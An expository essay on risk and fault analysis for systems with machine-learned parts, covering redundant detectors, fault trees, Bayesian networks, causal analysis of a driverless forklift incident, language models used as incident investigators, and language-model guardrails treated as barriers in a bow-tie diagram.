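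The most ambitious use of redundancy is a design for driverless freight trains. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, start from a tolerable hazard rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour for failing to report an obstacle. Their detection module has two channels, a neural network and a program that uses conventional image processing. The train carries three modules and brakes unless all of them agree that the track is clear. If each channel misses 4 per cent of obstacles and a train meets an obstacle or degraded images twice a day, the calculation is:

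1. One module misses the obstacle if both of its channels do: 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016.
2. All three modules miss it: 0.0016³ ≈ 4.1 × 10⁻⁹.
3. Two such encounters in 24 hours: 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ × 2/24 ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

The result is almost 300 times better than required, even though the system uses only cameras and each channel misses one obstacle in 25. It depends on all six channels failing independently. The train may miss at most about one obstacle in 830,000. Each channel misses about 33,000 of those, and if all six miss even two of the same obstacles for a shared reason, the design fails its target.

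To keep the channels independent, Gleirscher and colleagues separate the cameras, processors and power supplies, and expect the sensors to detect fog or snow and stop the train. They also propose a statistical test of whether the two image-processing channels rely on the same pixels, and retraining if they do. But two channels can use different pixels and both miss a grey object on grey ballast. The test could also fail to detect a slight dependence, and here even a tiny amount is enough to make the joint miss rate too high. Demonstrating directly that the rate is low enough would take about 2.5 million obstacles without a joint miss.

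### Looking for a shared cause after a failure

Suppose a car has hit a pedestrian, and the log shows that both of its networks reported an empty road. The investigator can replay the recorded sensor data through each channel separately. If one network now detects the pedestrian, the two networks did not share a blind spot, and she should look for a late result, a lost message or a hardware fault. If both miss again, she should repeat the test from the raw recording and bypass any step that the channels share, because a program that crops the images before they reach either network could have cut the pedestrian out.

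Two repeated misses may still be a coincidence. In the beta factor example above, shared causes account for 0.001 of the total 0.00108, so the odds favour a shared cause by about twelve to one. That ratio is only as reliable as the guess for β, but the investigator can gather more evidence by changing one feature of the recording at a time. If removing the glare lets both networks find the pedestrian, glare is probably the shared trigger. If one network finds the pedestrian only with less glare and the other only with a lighter coat, the scene probably triggered two separate weaknesses.

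She can then count misses in similar scenes. Suppose she has 200 recordings of pedestrians in low sun, of which the first network misses 60 and the second 50. If low sun is the only link between the failures, the number of recordings that both networks miss should be about 200 × 0.30 × 0.25 = 15. A count near 15 suggests that the remedy is a sensor that low sun does not affect. If the count is 45, something besides low sun links the failures.

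To find it, she needs a list of what went into each channel: training recordings, labels, the pretrained model that developers adapted, the written requirements and the preprocessing. Li and colleagues found that errors were substantially correlated among models that shared training data, algorithms or a base model. Two suppliers with different names may have started from the same public dataset or downloaded network, so she has to ask each supplier where its parts came from.

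Shared labels are easy to overlook. If one contractor labelled the images for both networks and skipped people half hidden behind parked cars, both networks learned to ignore such people. If the same contractor labelled the test set, the tests counted those misses as correct answers, so the measured error rates and the measured correlation between the two networks' errors were too low. The investigator therefore needs somebody else to label the crash recording and the similar scenes.

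To test a suspected shared cause, she can have one network retrained with that item corrected, as suggested for the Tempe crash, but she also needs a control copy retrained without the correction. If only the corrected version detects the pedestrian, and this happens over several training runs, the labels probably contributed to the miss. If both versions detect the pedestrian, the result is not evidence that the labels contributed.

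## Component fault trees, dynamic fault trees and Bayesian networks

An ordinary fault tree has no simple way to show that glare makes each of a car's two detectors somewhat more likely to miss a pedestrian. Its leaves are independent events that either occur or do not, and their order doesn't matter. Reliability engineers have developed several extensions that loosen these restrictions, and analysts have begun to apply them to systems with learned components.

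### Faults and deficiencies in one tree

A *component fault tree* splits one large fault tree into smaller ones, each attached to a part of the system. Errors enter a part's tree through its inputs and leave through its outputs, as signals do in the system. In one example from *Combination of component fault trees and Markov chains* (2021), two identical processors share a power supply. The analyst models the processor once, uses that model twice, and draws the power supply as a separate part. This makes the trees easier to maintain and reuse. *ArChes* (2021) points out that removing the connection points turns such a tree back into an ordinary one, so the method keeps all of the ordinary tree's assumptions about failure.

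The analyst still has to make assumptions about which errors pass from one part to the next. Reiter, Zeller and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Component Fault Trees using Error Effect Simulations*, call these assumptions subjective and check them by simulating the effects of errors.

In *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, Zeller, an engineer at Siemens, extends component fault trees to include causes where nothing is broken. He adds a second kind of leaf, the *deficiency*, which combines a weakness of a part with the triggering condition that exposes it, and calls the result a *component fault and deficiency tree*. He tried it on a small rover that brakes automatically. Ultrasonic sensors measure the distance to obstacles, a neural network looks for pedestrians in camera images, and a fusion component combines the two. He drew a tree for each part, from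 the actuators back to the sensors, under two top events, "collision" and "unintended stop". He then used the minimal cut sets to look for hazards that lacked a safeguard.

Suppose the rover brakes when either the network or the ultrasonic sensors report an obstacle. A collision then requires both to miss it, so a cut set might pair "the network fails to detect people in dark clothes at dusk" with "an ultrasonic sensor has failed". An unintended stop requires only one false report, so "the network misclassifies a poster as a person" is a cut set by itself. If the rover braked only when both reported an obstacle, one miss would be enough for a collision, and an unintended stop would require false reports from both.

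Zeller's lessons are mostly about teamwork. Different experts could write the trees for different parts and join them later, and they could describe some parts in more detail than others. He was assessing his own method on one rover and did not compare it with an ordinary fault tree. The problems he leaves open are more informative. He has no way to assign probabilities to deficiencies, and he doubts that one leaf should always combine a weakness with its trigger. The second problem arises, for example, when a pedestrian wears a thick dark coat, which is hard to see at dusk because it is dark and reflects ultrasound weakly because it is thick. If the analyst draws one deficiency for each sensor, a collision seems to require two separate events, although one coat causes both. Drawing the coat as its own event would show the shared cause.

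### Order and spares

A *dynamic fault tree* has gates that depend on time. The output of a *priority-AND gate* occurs only if its inputs fail in a stated order. A *spare gate* switches to a reserve part when the main one fails, and its output occurs when no reserves are left. Grimstad and Morozov (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Graph Neural Networks for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, explain that a part in such a tree can be dormant, active or failed, and that a *dormancy factor* lowers the failure probability of a dormant part. Analysts often solve these trees by converting them to Markov chains, which model a system as moving between states at given rates.

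Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2022), in *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing*, studied a drone that looks for a safe landing area in an emergency and has monitors that check its learned components during flight. This drone appeared much safer than one that only opens a parachute when it detects a failure. The following fault tree for a similar drone is invented.

Suppose a monitor opens a parachute if the network picks a dangerous landing site. The drone crashes if the monitor stops working before the network picks the site, but not if it stops afterwards, when the parachute is already open. If the monitor fails on 1 per cent of flights and the network picks a dangerous site on 2 per cent, an AND gate gives a crash probability of 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. A priority-AND gate gives half that, 0.0001, because two rare failures with constant rates are equally likely to happen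 in either order.

However, the network does not have a constant rate, because it picks a site only in an emergency. If emergencies tend to come at the end of a flight, when the battery is low, the monitor has had almost the whole flight in which to fail, and the probability is close to 0.0002 after all.

The spare gate has a similar weakness. A pump in storage may rust, but frozen weights do not age, so an analyst would set the landing network's dormancy factor to zero and treat the network as new when the drone needs it. But that happens after something else has gone wrong, often in difficult conditions. Suppose that normal navigation fails on one flight in 1,000, that half of these failures happen in fog, and that the network picks a dangerous site 2 per cent of the time in clear air and 30 per cent of the time in fog. An analyst who uses the clear-air figure would put the probability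 of both failures at 0.00002 per flight. The correct figure is 0.001 × (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.30) = 0.00016, eight times as high.

Dynamic fault trees also have a dependence gate for a single event that makes several parts fail, such as a power cut that stops every part on the circuit. Fog only makes errors more likely, so an analyst needs probabilities instead of gates to model its effect.

### Turning a gate into a table

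A *Bayesian network* is a diagram of uncertain facts joined by arrows, and is unrelated to a neural network. In failure analysis, the arrows usually run from causes to effects. Each fact is a node with a *conditional probability table*, which lists how likely its states are for every combination of states of the nodes that point to it. *Advancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Dai and Kantarci, 2025) describes how to convert a fault tree into a Bayesian network. Every event becomes a node with two states, every leaf keeps its probability, and every gate becomes a table of zeros and ones.

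Take a car that hits a pedestrian if both of its detectors miss her. The AND gate becomes this table:

| Detector A misses | Detector B misses | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 |
| Yes | No | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | 1 |

Converting a fault tree to a Bayesian network adds no information by itself. If two detectors each miss 1 per cent of pedestrians independently, the crash probability is 0.0001 in both models.

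Now add a node for fog, with an arrow to each detector. Suppose that 5 per cent of encounters happen in fog, and that each detector misses 10 per cent of pedestrians in fog and 0.5 per cent otherwise. If nothing but fog links the two detectors:

P(fog and crash) = 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0005

P(no fog and crash) = 0.95 × 0.005 × 0.005 ≈ 0.000024

P(crash) ≈ 0.000524

Each detector still misses about 1 per cent of pedestrians overall, but a crash is five times as likely as the AND gate suggested. After a crash, the investigator can also work backwards:

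P(fog, given a crash) = 0.0005 / 0.000524 ≈ 0.95

Before the crash, the probability of fog was 0.05. The change from that value matters more than the probability after the crash, because a condition that is present in most crashes may also be present on most trips. Dai (2025), in *Bayesian Validation Based Fault Tree Analysis for Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, calls weather and occlusion the main contributors to missed objects, with probabilities of 45.76 and 58.72 per cent after a miss. If the probability of occlusion were already 55 per cent before the miss, the second figure would be weak evidence that occlusion contributes to misses.

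If the weather record shows that the night of the crash was clear, the calculation gives a probability of 100 per cent that two unrelated misses caused the crash, because the network contains no other explanation for a crash on a clear night. It has no nodes for low sun or shared labelling errors. A fault tree can have the same gap, but an investigator may overlook it more easily when the result is a probability of 100 per cent.

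The tables can also contain probabilities between zero and one. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) describes a car with two sensors whose combined output misses an object with a probability of 0.95 when both sensors miss it. A node in the paper can also have more than two states, so an object can be largely, partly or not at all hidden. In the paper's invented example, dense traffic affects both sensors, and joint misses are almost ten times as likely in dense traffic as in light traffic. About 82 per cent of that increase comes through the second sensor alone, 2 per cent through the first alone, and the rest from traffic affecting both at once. An engineer would therefore start with the second sensor.

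### Where the probabilities come from

The fog example depends on the miss rate of 10 per cent in fog. If an expert had guessed 3 per cent, the probability of fog after the crash would be 65 per cent. With a guess of 20 per cent, it would be 99 per cent. An investigator would check fog first either way, but the two guesses give crash probabilities that differ by a factor of 29. Rough guesses are therefore less of a problem for an investigator deciding where to look first than for a regulator deciding whether the car is safe enough. Gansch and colleagues consider expert probabilities prone to bias, and prefer to have experts draw the arrows and to use data to fill in the tables.

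Filling in the table takes a lot of data. Estimating a miss rate of 10 per cent to within two percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about 860 encounters in fog. If 5 per cent of encounters are in fog, that means recording about 17,000 encounters in total. Each added cause at least doubles the number of rows in the table. If 30 per cent of encounters are in the dark, 5 per cent involve a child, and fog, darkness and the presence of a child are independent, estimating the miss rate for children on foggy nights with the same precision takes about 1.15 million encounters.

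A Bayesian network can produce precise results wherever the probabilities in its tables come from. Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, simulated a line of cars in which a neural network reads speed-limit signs. A monitor flags images that differ too much from the training images for the sign the neural network reports. Without the monitor, the Bayesian network could rate a car as most likely "fully safe" when it had misread a sign and was speeding. With a flag, the most likely state became "critical ML failure". Its probability was 54.08 per cent in all six flagged cases in which the car kept to the limit it had read, including one in which it had read the sign correctly. The decimals come from the tables, and only the flag carries information about the particular image.

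### Filling the tables from lidar recordings

Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer (2021), in *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving*, used recordings from a car with four lidars, driven mostly on highways near Stuttgart. A neural network detected objects in the data. Two experts proposed causes of missed objects and drew a Bayesian network with seven nodes. In the Bayesian network, weather affects the road surface and the light, which affect reflections. Reflections, occlusion and truncation (only part of the object being in view) affect whether the neural network misses the object.

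The researchers divided the area around the car into cells of 20 by 10 metres and gave each cell its own tables. Each entry is a simple proportion, the share of objects recorded under given conditions that the neural network missed. It missed fewer objects near the car and more that were largely hidden. But the area has 140 cells, and "around twenty thousand" recorded instances leave only about 140 for each, before the researchers split them by weather, light and occlusion. (A companion paper gives the same total but then counts about 200,000 data points, so the real number may be ten times higher.)

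The miss rate for fully visible objects was zero in some cells but higher in neighbouring ones, and the experts asked for more data. If a cell contained 20 such objects and the neural network detected all of them, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14 per cent. A zero is especially harmful after an accident, because no evidence can raise the probability of a miss above zero, even if the log records one.

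Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer used a single known condition, such as the weather, to predict whether the neural network would miss an object, with an accuracy of 72 to 76 per cent. This accuracy is hard to interpret without the overall miss rate. If the network missed a quarter of all objects, always predicting "detected" would be right 75 per cent of the time.

In the companion paper, Adee and colleagues looked for triggering conditions that the experts had left out:

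1. They learned the tables from 80 per cent of the data.
2. In the other 20 per cent, they flagged scenes with more improbable outcomes than chance would explain at the 5 per cent level. These were about 3.7 per cent of the test scenes.
3. Experts inspected the flagged scenes and proposed conditions that might explain them.
4. The researchers added a proposed condition to the Bayesian network and repeated the test. If it flagged fewer scenes, the condition probably helped to explain the data.

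The experts inspected 62 scenes with missed objects and suggested a new condition in 33. They mentioned heavy traffic and vehicle dimensions most often, 20 times each. Eight mentions concerned labelling errors, so the reference data were wrong in those scenes.

| Change to the Bayesian network | Node tested | Change in flagged scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add traffic density | Missed objects | −24.5% | Accepted |
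| Add traffic density | Occlusion | −49.5% | Accepted |
| Add traffic density | Reflection | +7.8% | Rejected |
| Add vehicle activity, such as parked or moving | Missed objects | +29.0% | Rejected |
| Add highway or urban setting | Missed objects | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
| Remove truncation | Missed objects | +0.5% | Inconclusive |

The setting remained inconclusive because only 863 data points came from urban roads, compared with 199,645 from highways.

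Here the Bayesian network pointed to traffic density, which the experts had overlooked, and the test reduced the recordings to a number of scenes that people could inspect. This result does not establish that traffic causes misses, since Adee and colleagues concede that a missing third variable may be responsible. They also warn that training and test data are usually highly correlated, which makes it harder for the test to find anything new.

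### Choosing a repair

The direction of the arrows matters when an engineer decides what to change. In another invented example, Gansch and colleagues consider a camera-based detector that misses 5.5 per cent of objects. If an engineer could set the brightness without changing the weather, the detector would miss 5.9 per cent at high brightness and 5.1 per cent at medium. Brightening the images would still look like a good repair to someone who compared only the detector's miss rates, which from their tables are 4.8 per cent when objects are bright and 5.3 per cent when brightness is medium. The rate is lower for bright objects because objects are bright mainly in sunny weather, which makes detection easier for other reasons.

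Gansch and colleagues then add a processing step that adjusts the images. Brightening them raises the overall miss rate to 5.66 per cent, while shifting them towards medium brightness lowers it to 5.39 per cent. The engineer could not have foreseen the increase from recordings alone, because the correlation between brightness and misses is the same whichever way the arrows point. She has to know that weather affects both, and to have recorded the weather.

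### A budget of 100 FIT

Hardware engineers often state failure rates in *FIT* (failures in time), where one FIT is one failure per billion hours of operation. Dai and Kantarci start from a limit of 100 FIT for collisions of an automated car, or one collision per ten million hours. ISO 26262 sets this limit for random hardware failures, and they acknowledge that they apply it only notionally to the whole system. A car at this limit would have a collision probability of about 0.001 over 10,000 hours.

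They divide this budget of 100 FIT by assigning random failure rates to the 29 leaves of a fault tree, and average over ten repetitions. They report that perception accounts for 46.06 FIT, more than any other subsystem. Eighteen of the leaves can each cause a collision alone, and their average rates add up to the whole budget.

| Subsystem | Leaves that suffice alone | Equal share of 100 FIT | Reported share |
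|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 8 | 44.4 | 46.06 |
| Decision-making | 3 | 16.7 | 18.85 |
| Motion control | 3 | 16.7 | 16.16 |
| External factors | 4 | 22.2 | 18.93 |

Perception leads mainly because the tree has more leaves for it. If the analysts had combined "failure to detect existing objects", "misclassification" and "detecting non-existent objects" into one leaf, perception would have had 6 of 16 leaves, and an equal division would have given it 37.5 FIT. The Bayesian network made from the tree gave the same collision probability of 0.001, which Dai and Kantarci take as confirmation that the models are consistent. The match confirms that they copied the gates correctly, but it is not evidence of how real cars behave.

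FIT suits perception poorly, as the individual rates show. "Failure to detect existing objects" has a rate of 6.46 FIT, or one failure in 155 million hours. Real detectors miss objects far more often, and most misses do no harm, so the figure makes sense only if the leaf means a miss that leads to a collision.

Even then, the hourly rate depends on how many pedestrians the car meets, just as the narrow radar's rate of late detections depended on the road. If the car meets ten pedestrians an hour in town, staying within 6.46 FIT allows only one harmful miss in about 1.5 billion encounters. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 4.6 billion encounters without a harmful miss. An analyst who needs an hourly rate to combine with that of the brakes can multiply the probability of a harmful miss per encounter by the number of encounters per hour. The analyst should record both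 numbers so that an investigator can replace the number of encounters per hour with the figure for the road where the crash happened.

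## Tracing a single incident through a fault tree

Failure probabilities can help an investigator decide where to look first, but they can't establish what happened in a particular accident. To find that out, she uses the fault tree without the probabilities. She marks each basic event as observed, excluded or unknown, then asks which of the observed events were causes. Identifying the causes needs care because a fault can be present without contributing to the accident.

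### Marking the leaves

Suppose a driverless forklift has run into a pallet. Its fault tree has four basic events:

- M: the classifier missed the pallet
- U: the ultrasonic sensor missed the pallet
- B: the main brake failed
- P: the parking brake, which serves as a backup, failed

The forklift hits the pallet if both detectors miss it (M and U) or if both the main brake (B) and the parking brake (P) fail, so the minimal cut sets are M·U and B·P. The log contains no report from either detector, and a mechanic finds that the main brake had leaked all its fluid, so the investigator marks M, U and B as observed. The collision wrecked the parking brake, so P stays unknown.

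She runs two checks to see how much the unknown events matter. She first assumes that none of them occurred. If the observed events still include a complete minimal cut set, as they do here with M·U, the tree already explains the collision. She then assumes that all of them occurred. If no cut set is complete even then, the tree omits the real cause. She doesn't need to try other combinations for either check, because in an ordinary fault tree an additional failure never prevents the top event.

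### From cut sets to causes

The simplest test of a cause, from the European Commission, is to remove one event and see whether the top event still occurs. If the parking brake worked, removing either M or U prevents the collision but removing B does not, so the leak did not cause this collision, though it still needs repair.

If the parking brake had also failed, the test would find no cause, because one of the two cut sets would always remain complete.

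Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of an *actual cause*, designed for such cases, lets the investigator control other events while she tests one. To test M, she can suppose that the parking brake worked, in which case the collision depends on M. In *Actual causality in fault trees*, Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026) work out what three versions of the definition mean for a fault tree. The original version allows such suppositions fairly freely. The updated version is stricter about events that could have caused the failure only together with something that never happened. The modified version lets the investigator hold other events only at their actual values, but a cause can then consist of several events.

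In a tree where each event feeds only one gate, an event is a cause under both the original and updated versions if it belongs to a minimal cut set whose members all occurred. Under the modified version, a cause is a smallest set of observed events whose removal would have prevented the top event.

| Events that occurred | Simple removal test | Updated version | Modified version |
|---|---|---|---|
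| M, U | M; U | M; U | M; U |
| M, U, B | M; U | M; U | M; U |
| M, U, B, P | None | M; U; B; P | M with B; M with P; U with B; U with P |

The classifier's miss is therefore a cause under the updated version whether or not the parking brake worked. An engineer choosing repairs learns more from the modified version. If all four events occurred, correcting the classifier alone would not have prevented the collision, but correcting one of the brakes as well would have.

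Fault trees with the same minimal cut sets can still give different causes for the same incident. In an example from Caltais and colleagues, a canal lock fails to open for migrating fish if the electricity fails, or if both the public and the lock operator fail to raise the alert. Suppose the electricity and the public fail, but the operator does not. The public's failure is then not a cause. An analyst could redraw the same logic as "electricity or public fails" AND "electricity or operator fails". With the redrawn tree, the public's failure is a cause under the original version of Halpern and Pearl's definition of causation, but not under the updated version. Caltais and colleagues defend this sensitivity to the tree's structure because a gate can represent a real event, which might also occur for reasons missing from the tree. The sensitivity gives investigators a reason to prefer one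 of the later versions of the definition, and to draw only gates that correspond to something real.

The forklift's tree also omits the order of events. The forklift never received a command to stop, so it never used its brakes, yet the table treats failed brakes and missed detections alike. The investigator could reword B and P as "failed when commanded" and exclude both. But she could then no longer test M just by removing it, because a detection would have triggered a brake command, and the brakes might have failed.

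### If the classifier had not missed the pallet

For a failed brake, the counterfactual is simply a working brake of the same type in the same place. The classifier was not broken, so we cannot imagine replacing it with a working copy. A network that detects this pallet would have different weights and might have behaved differently all the way down the aisle. Changing the scene instead might remove U along with M, if the same feature of the pallet hid it from both detectors.

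The cleanest test changes only the network's output. The investigator inserts "pallet ahead" into the recorded messages and runs the rest of the software in simulation, with the brakes as the mechanic found them. This tests whether the collision happened because the network missed the pallet, but it doesn't explain why the network missed it.

She also has to decide when to insert the detection. If the forklift travels at 2 m/s and takes half a second to react, it covers one metre before it brakes. At a deceleration of 1 m/s², it needs another two metres to stop. A detection 2.5 metres from the pallet comes too late, so the leaf should read "the classifier had not reported the pallet by the time the forklift was three metres away".

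### Replaying the model

As with the No Entry sign, the investigator replays the stored input to check whether the network itself produced the miss. If the network now detects the pallet, something else was different during the incident, such as the software version, the preprocessing or a lost message. Rounding can also change the result if the score was close to the threshold. A score of 0.4999 on the forklift's processor may come out as 0.5001 on a laboratory computer, so she should compare scores as well as decisions.

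If the classifier is a language model that draws its answer at random, investigators can learn what it answered at the time only from the log, because replays show only how often it gives each answer. If it misses the pallet in 4 per cent of replays, it would usually have detected the pallet with nothing changed. A repair can only lower that percentage. tianpan.co's *The Postmortem With No Root Cause* (2026), a software practitioner's blog post, recommends explaining why a bad output was likely enough to occur and what the engineers changed to make it less likely. In its example, an assistant's rate of unfounded approvals falls from an estimated 4 to 0.3 per cent on one kind of case.

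Such a claim takes many replays to support. If a repair did nothing and the failure rate is still 4 per cent, there is a 44 per cent chance that 20 replays will show no failure. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 0.3 per cent takes about 1,000 replays without a failure. Caltais and colleagues leave probabilities to future work, so their definitions cover what the model did in the incident but not how often it would do it again.

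Replay may be impossible if the provider has retired a hosted model or an update has overwritten the one in the vehicle. The investigator can still mark M from the log, but she can no longer vary the input to find what triggered the miss. Running the successor does not replace this test. Uber's later software recognized the pedestrian in the Tempe recording, but the original software had still failed to classify her.

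### Records to keep

Most of these records are easy to save at the time and hard to reconstruct later.

| Record | Why the investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| Raw sensor data, before cropping or resizing | To replay the miss and test the preprocessing |
| Weights, software version, settings and threshold | To run the same model |
| Outputs and scores, with the times they reached the next component | To mark the leaf and detect late or lost messages |
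| For a language model, the full input, including hidden instructions and retrieved documents, and the sampling settings | To measure how often the output recurs |
| Status of the other sensors and the brakes | To mark the other leaves |
| Changes since release, and who approved them | To explain why the system was in that state |

Ezell and colleagues also want investigators to have the system's documentation and information about the tools an AI agent can use. Sidhu and colleagues add organisational records, such as the register of accepted risks and the procedure for escalating a concern. They note that a company using a model may be unable to monitor all user inputs, and that logging user data raises privacy concerns. If nobody kept the input, the investigator has to mark some events as unknown.

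### Language models as investigators

Filling in a fault tree takes time, so researchers have tried giving the work to language models. Mylius (2024), in *Root Cause Analysis of AI Safety Incidents*, had language models read incident reports and infer possible causes. The four-week course project aimed to collect causes from many past incidents, and perhaps from imagined future ones, to help prevent recurrences. Mylius recommends the approach only with "due consideration to its capabilities and shortcomings". One shortcoming is that press reports seldom include the failed model's input or logs, so a language model can use them to suggest leaves for a tree but can rarely mark those leaves as observed or excluded.

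Mylius later developed the AI Incident Tracker, which uses language models to sort reported incidents into categories, according to a profile at the MIT AI Risk Repository. A pilot in the repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared eight models with two expert reviewers on ten incidents. All eight matched the reviewers' agreed labels for type of cause more often than the reviewers had matched each other. But these labels cover things like the stage of development the harm came from and whether it was intentional, which is much less than a root cause. When the researchers ran each model three times on the same reports, the most consistent model repeated its labels 94 per cent of the time and the least consistent 69 per cent.

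Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026), in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, gave a language model much better evidence. They took 12 solved software incidents from Volvo's driverless mining trucks, each with a short ticket, a vehicle recording and the source code from just before the repair. One model, Claude Sonnet 5, worked on each incident in several separate sessions:

1. An intake session removed any suspected cause from the ticket and passed it to a single session for checking. The other sessions received only the symptoms.
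2. Conventional programs picked out unusual signals, and the model condensed them into a timeline for all the sessions.
3. One session drew a fault tree and a causal graph. Another used the five whys, a fishbone diagram and Kepner-Tregoe analysis, which compares where and when a problem occurred with where and when it could have occurred but did not. Others traced the code and looked for recent changes that might have introduced the fault.
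4. The workflow merged matching hypotheses and ranked them, giving extra credit to those that several sessions had proposed.

In the fault-tree session, every path from the top event to a leaf became a hypothesis. This works when a path passes only through OR gates, but a path through an AND gate is only part of a cut set, so it cannot explain the failure alone.

The researchers compared the three highest-ranked hypotheses with the actual repair, and did the same for those from a single agent with the same model and tools.

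| Located correctly, out of 12 incidents | Several sessions | Single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Module | 11 | 9 |
| File | 10 | 8 |
| Function | 6 | 4 |

The workflow's advantage over the single agent is small. The workflow located the fault more precisely in four incidents, the single agent did so in two, and they tied in six. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven among the six untied incidents would occur 69 per cent of the time. The workflow cost a median of $8.69 per incident, compared with $0.94 for the single agent.

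Finding the right file is also easier than explaining the failure. Two engineers who knew the repairs judged the workflow's explanations. The first engineer accepted at least one of the top three explanations in nine incidents, and the second did so in only four. In three incidents, the workflow named a file or module that the repair had changed, but both engineers rejected every explanation.

The fault-tree session and the session that used the five whys and the fishbone each contributed to six of the nine best accepted hypotheses. The study therefore gives little reason to prefer one tool over another, and it cannot separate the effects of the five whys from those of the fishbone. The faults it describes were ordinary coding defects, such as geometry errors and mishandled states, so the workflow's accuracy may not carry over to a leaf like M. The workflow did not rerun any incident, so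 none of its hypotheses was tested counterfactually.

### Agreement between analyses by the same model

Eight of the nine best accepted hypotheses came from two or more sessions, but this supports ranking by agreement only if rejected hypotheses came from fewer sessions. The more lenient engineer accepted the top-ranked hypothesis in seven of nine incidents, compared with about 4.7 expected from random order. By the stricter engineer's judgments, the ranking did no better than random order.

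Agreement between sessions is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose each session returns the true cause half the time and one particular plausible wrong cause a fifth of the time. If three independent sessions agree on one of these two causes, the odds that they are right are 0.5³ to 0.2³, or about 16 to 1. If the sessions always give the same answer, the odds are 0.5 to 0.2, or 2.5 to 1, the same as for one session.

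Sessions of one model probably fall between these extremes. They use different methods but have the same weights and, in Seegers and colleagues' workflow, the same timeline. If a missing message caused the failure and the programs that build the timeline did not detect the gap, every session starts without the most important clue.

Clegg, Habli and McDermid (2024), in *Using GPT-4 to Generate Failure Logic*, found that repeated runs can produce the same mistake. They had GPT-4, by now an old model, draw fault trees from short system descriptions, with 15 to 20 analyses of each system. Many errors changed from run to run, but some did not. One aircraft needed both of its air-conditioning packs, so the failure of either was enough to cut off the cabin air. GPT-4 always joined the two failures with an AND gate, possibly because the description contained the word "both". If each pack failed independently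 with probability 0.01, the AND gate would put the probability of losing cabin air at 0.0001 instead of about 0.02, and generating the same tree 20 times would not reduce that error.

Ranking by agreement can also push a correct explanation down the list. In one of the Volvo incidents, a truck sometimes drove onto a ramp edge that represented a forbidden drop-off. The person who filed the ticket blamed the speed control, and all three of the single agent's hypotheses followed that theory. In the workflow, only the session that drew the fault tree found the fault, which was that the software stopped searching for terrain the truck could not drive on whenever the truck briefly exceeded a speed threshold. All the raters accepted this explanation, but it ranked third because no other session had proposed it. An engineer could test it by replaying the recording with the terrain search kept on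 and checking whether the software detects the edge.

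## Classifiers and guardrails as barriers in a bow-tie diagram

Companies that run language models often use *guardrails* to stop harmful answers before they reach users. A guardrail is a filter, classifier or rule that checks a model's inputs or outputs. An analyst would draw guardrails as barriers in a bow-tie diagram. The chemical and oil industries wrote rules about what counts as a barrier because they found that people will draw almost anything as one.

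### The process industry's tests

*Bow Ties in Risk Management* (2018), by the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) and the Energy Institute, sets out the rules for barriers. Preventive barriers come before the top event, and mitigating barriers, which need only reduce the harm, come after it. Every barrier must be effective, independent and auditable, and an active barrier must also detect, decide and act. In one example, a sensor measures the pressure, a controller determines that it is too high, and a valve closes. Neither the sensor nor the valve is a barrier by itself.

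A *degradation factor* is anything that weakens a barrier, such as rust, and a *degradation control* is a measure against it, such as maintenance. Degradation controls do not count as barriers. CCPS cites a drilling contractor whose diagram had 20 preventive and 32 mitigating barriers, most of them probably degradation controls. An AI company could similarly list its content policy, staff training and pre-release tests as barriers, though none of them stops a reply from reaching a user.

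A barrier that passes the tests is assigned a probability of failure on demand. *Barrier Diagram (bow tie) Quality Issues for Operating Managers* describes each barrier as an AND gate, because harm gets past it only if there is a demand on the barrier and the barrier fails. In layer of protection analysis, which is often used with bow-ties, the analyst therefore multiplies the frequency of the threat by the failure probability of each independent layer. If an assistant composes 100 dangerous answers a month and a filter misses 5 per cent of them, five a month reach users. For comparison, IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for automatic safety functions, requires a function at its lowest integrity level to fail on fewer than one in ten demands, and a function at the next level to fail on fewer than one in a hundred.

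### Testing an output classifier

An output classifier is a model, usually smaller than the one it guards, that gives each reply a score for harmfulness.

A classifier's score only covers detection. A threshold turns the score into a decision, and other software has to act on it by withholding the reply. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), when a classifier flags a biology request to the company's language model Claude Fable 5, the system sends the request to a less capable model, Opus 5. Opus 5 is then part of the barrier. A weaker model is safer for a question about pathogens because it can help less, but it might give a worse answer to a question about a child's medicine.

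A barrier must be **effective** against the danger on its line of the diagram. A classifier trained to recognise weapons recipes does nothing against a wrong dose, so it does not belong on that line. Even a classifier trained on medical harm needs enough information to recognise the danger, since an adult dose looks harmless unless you know that the patient is two years old. Anthropic replaced separate classifiers for requests and replies with one that examines both together. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this cut successful attacks by more than half in tests by human attackers.

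**Independent.** Under the CCPS definition, no significant common mode of failure may degrade two barriers at once. The ATLAS particle detector at CERN comes close to this ideal, with a dedicated safety system that can shut down equipment independently of the routine controls (Sakharov, 2026, *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*). Guardrails often share a base model, training data or a written policy with the assistant they guard. Anthropic's newer system includes a *probe*, a small classifier that works on the guarded model's internal activity. Yet Anthropic found that the probe and an external classifier each caught things the other missed. Shared parts are therefore a reason to measure the dependence between barriers, but they don't show how strong it is.

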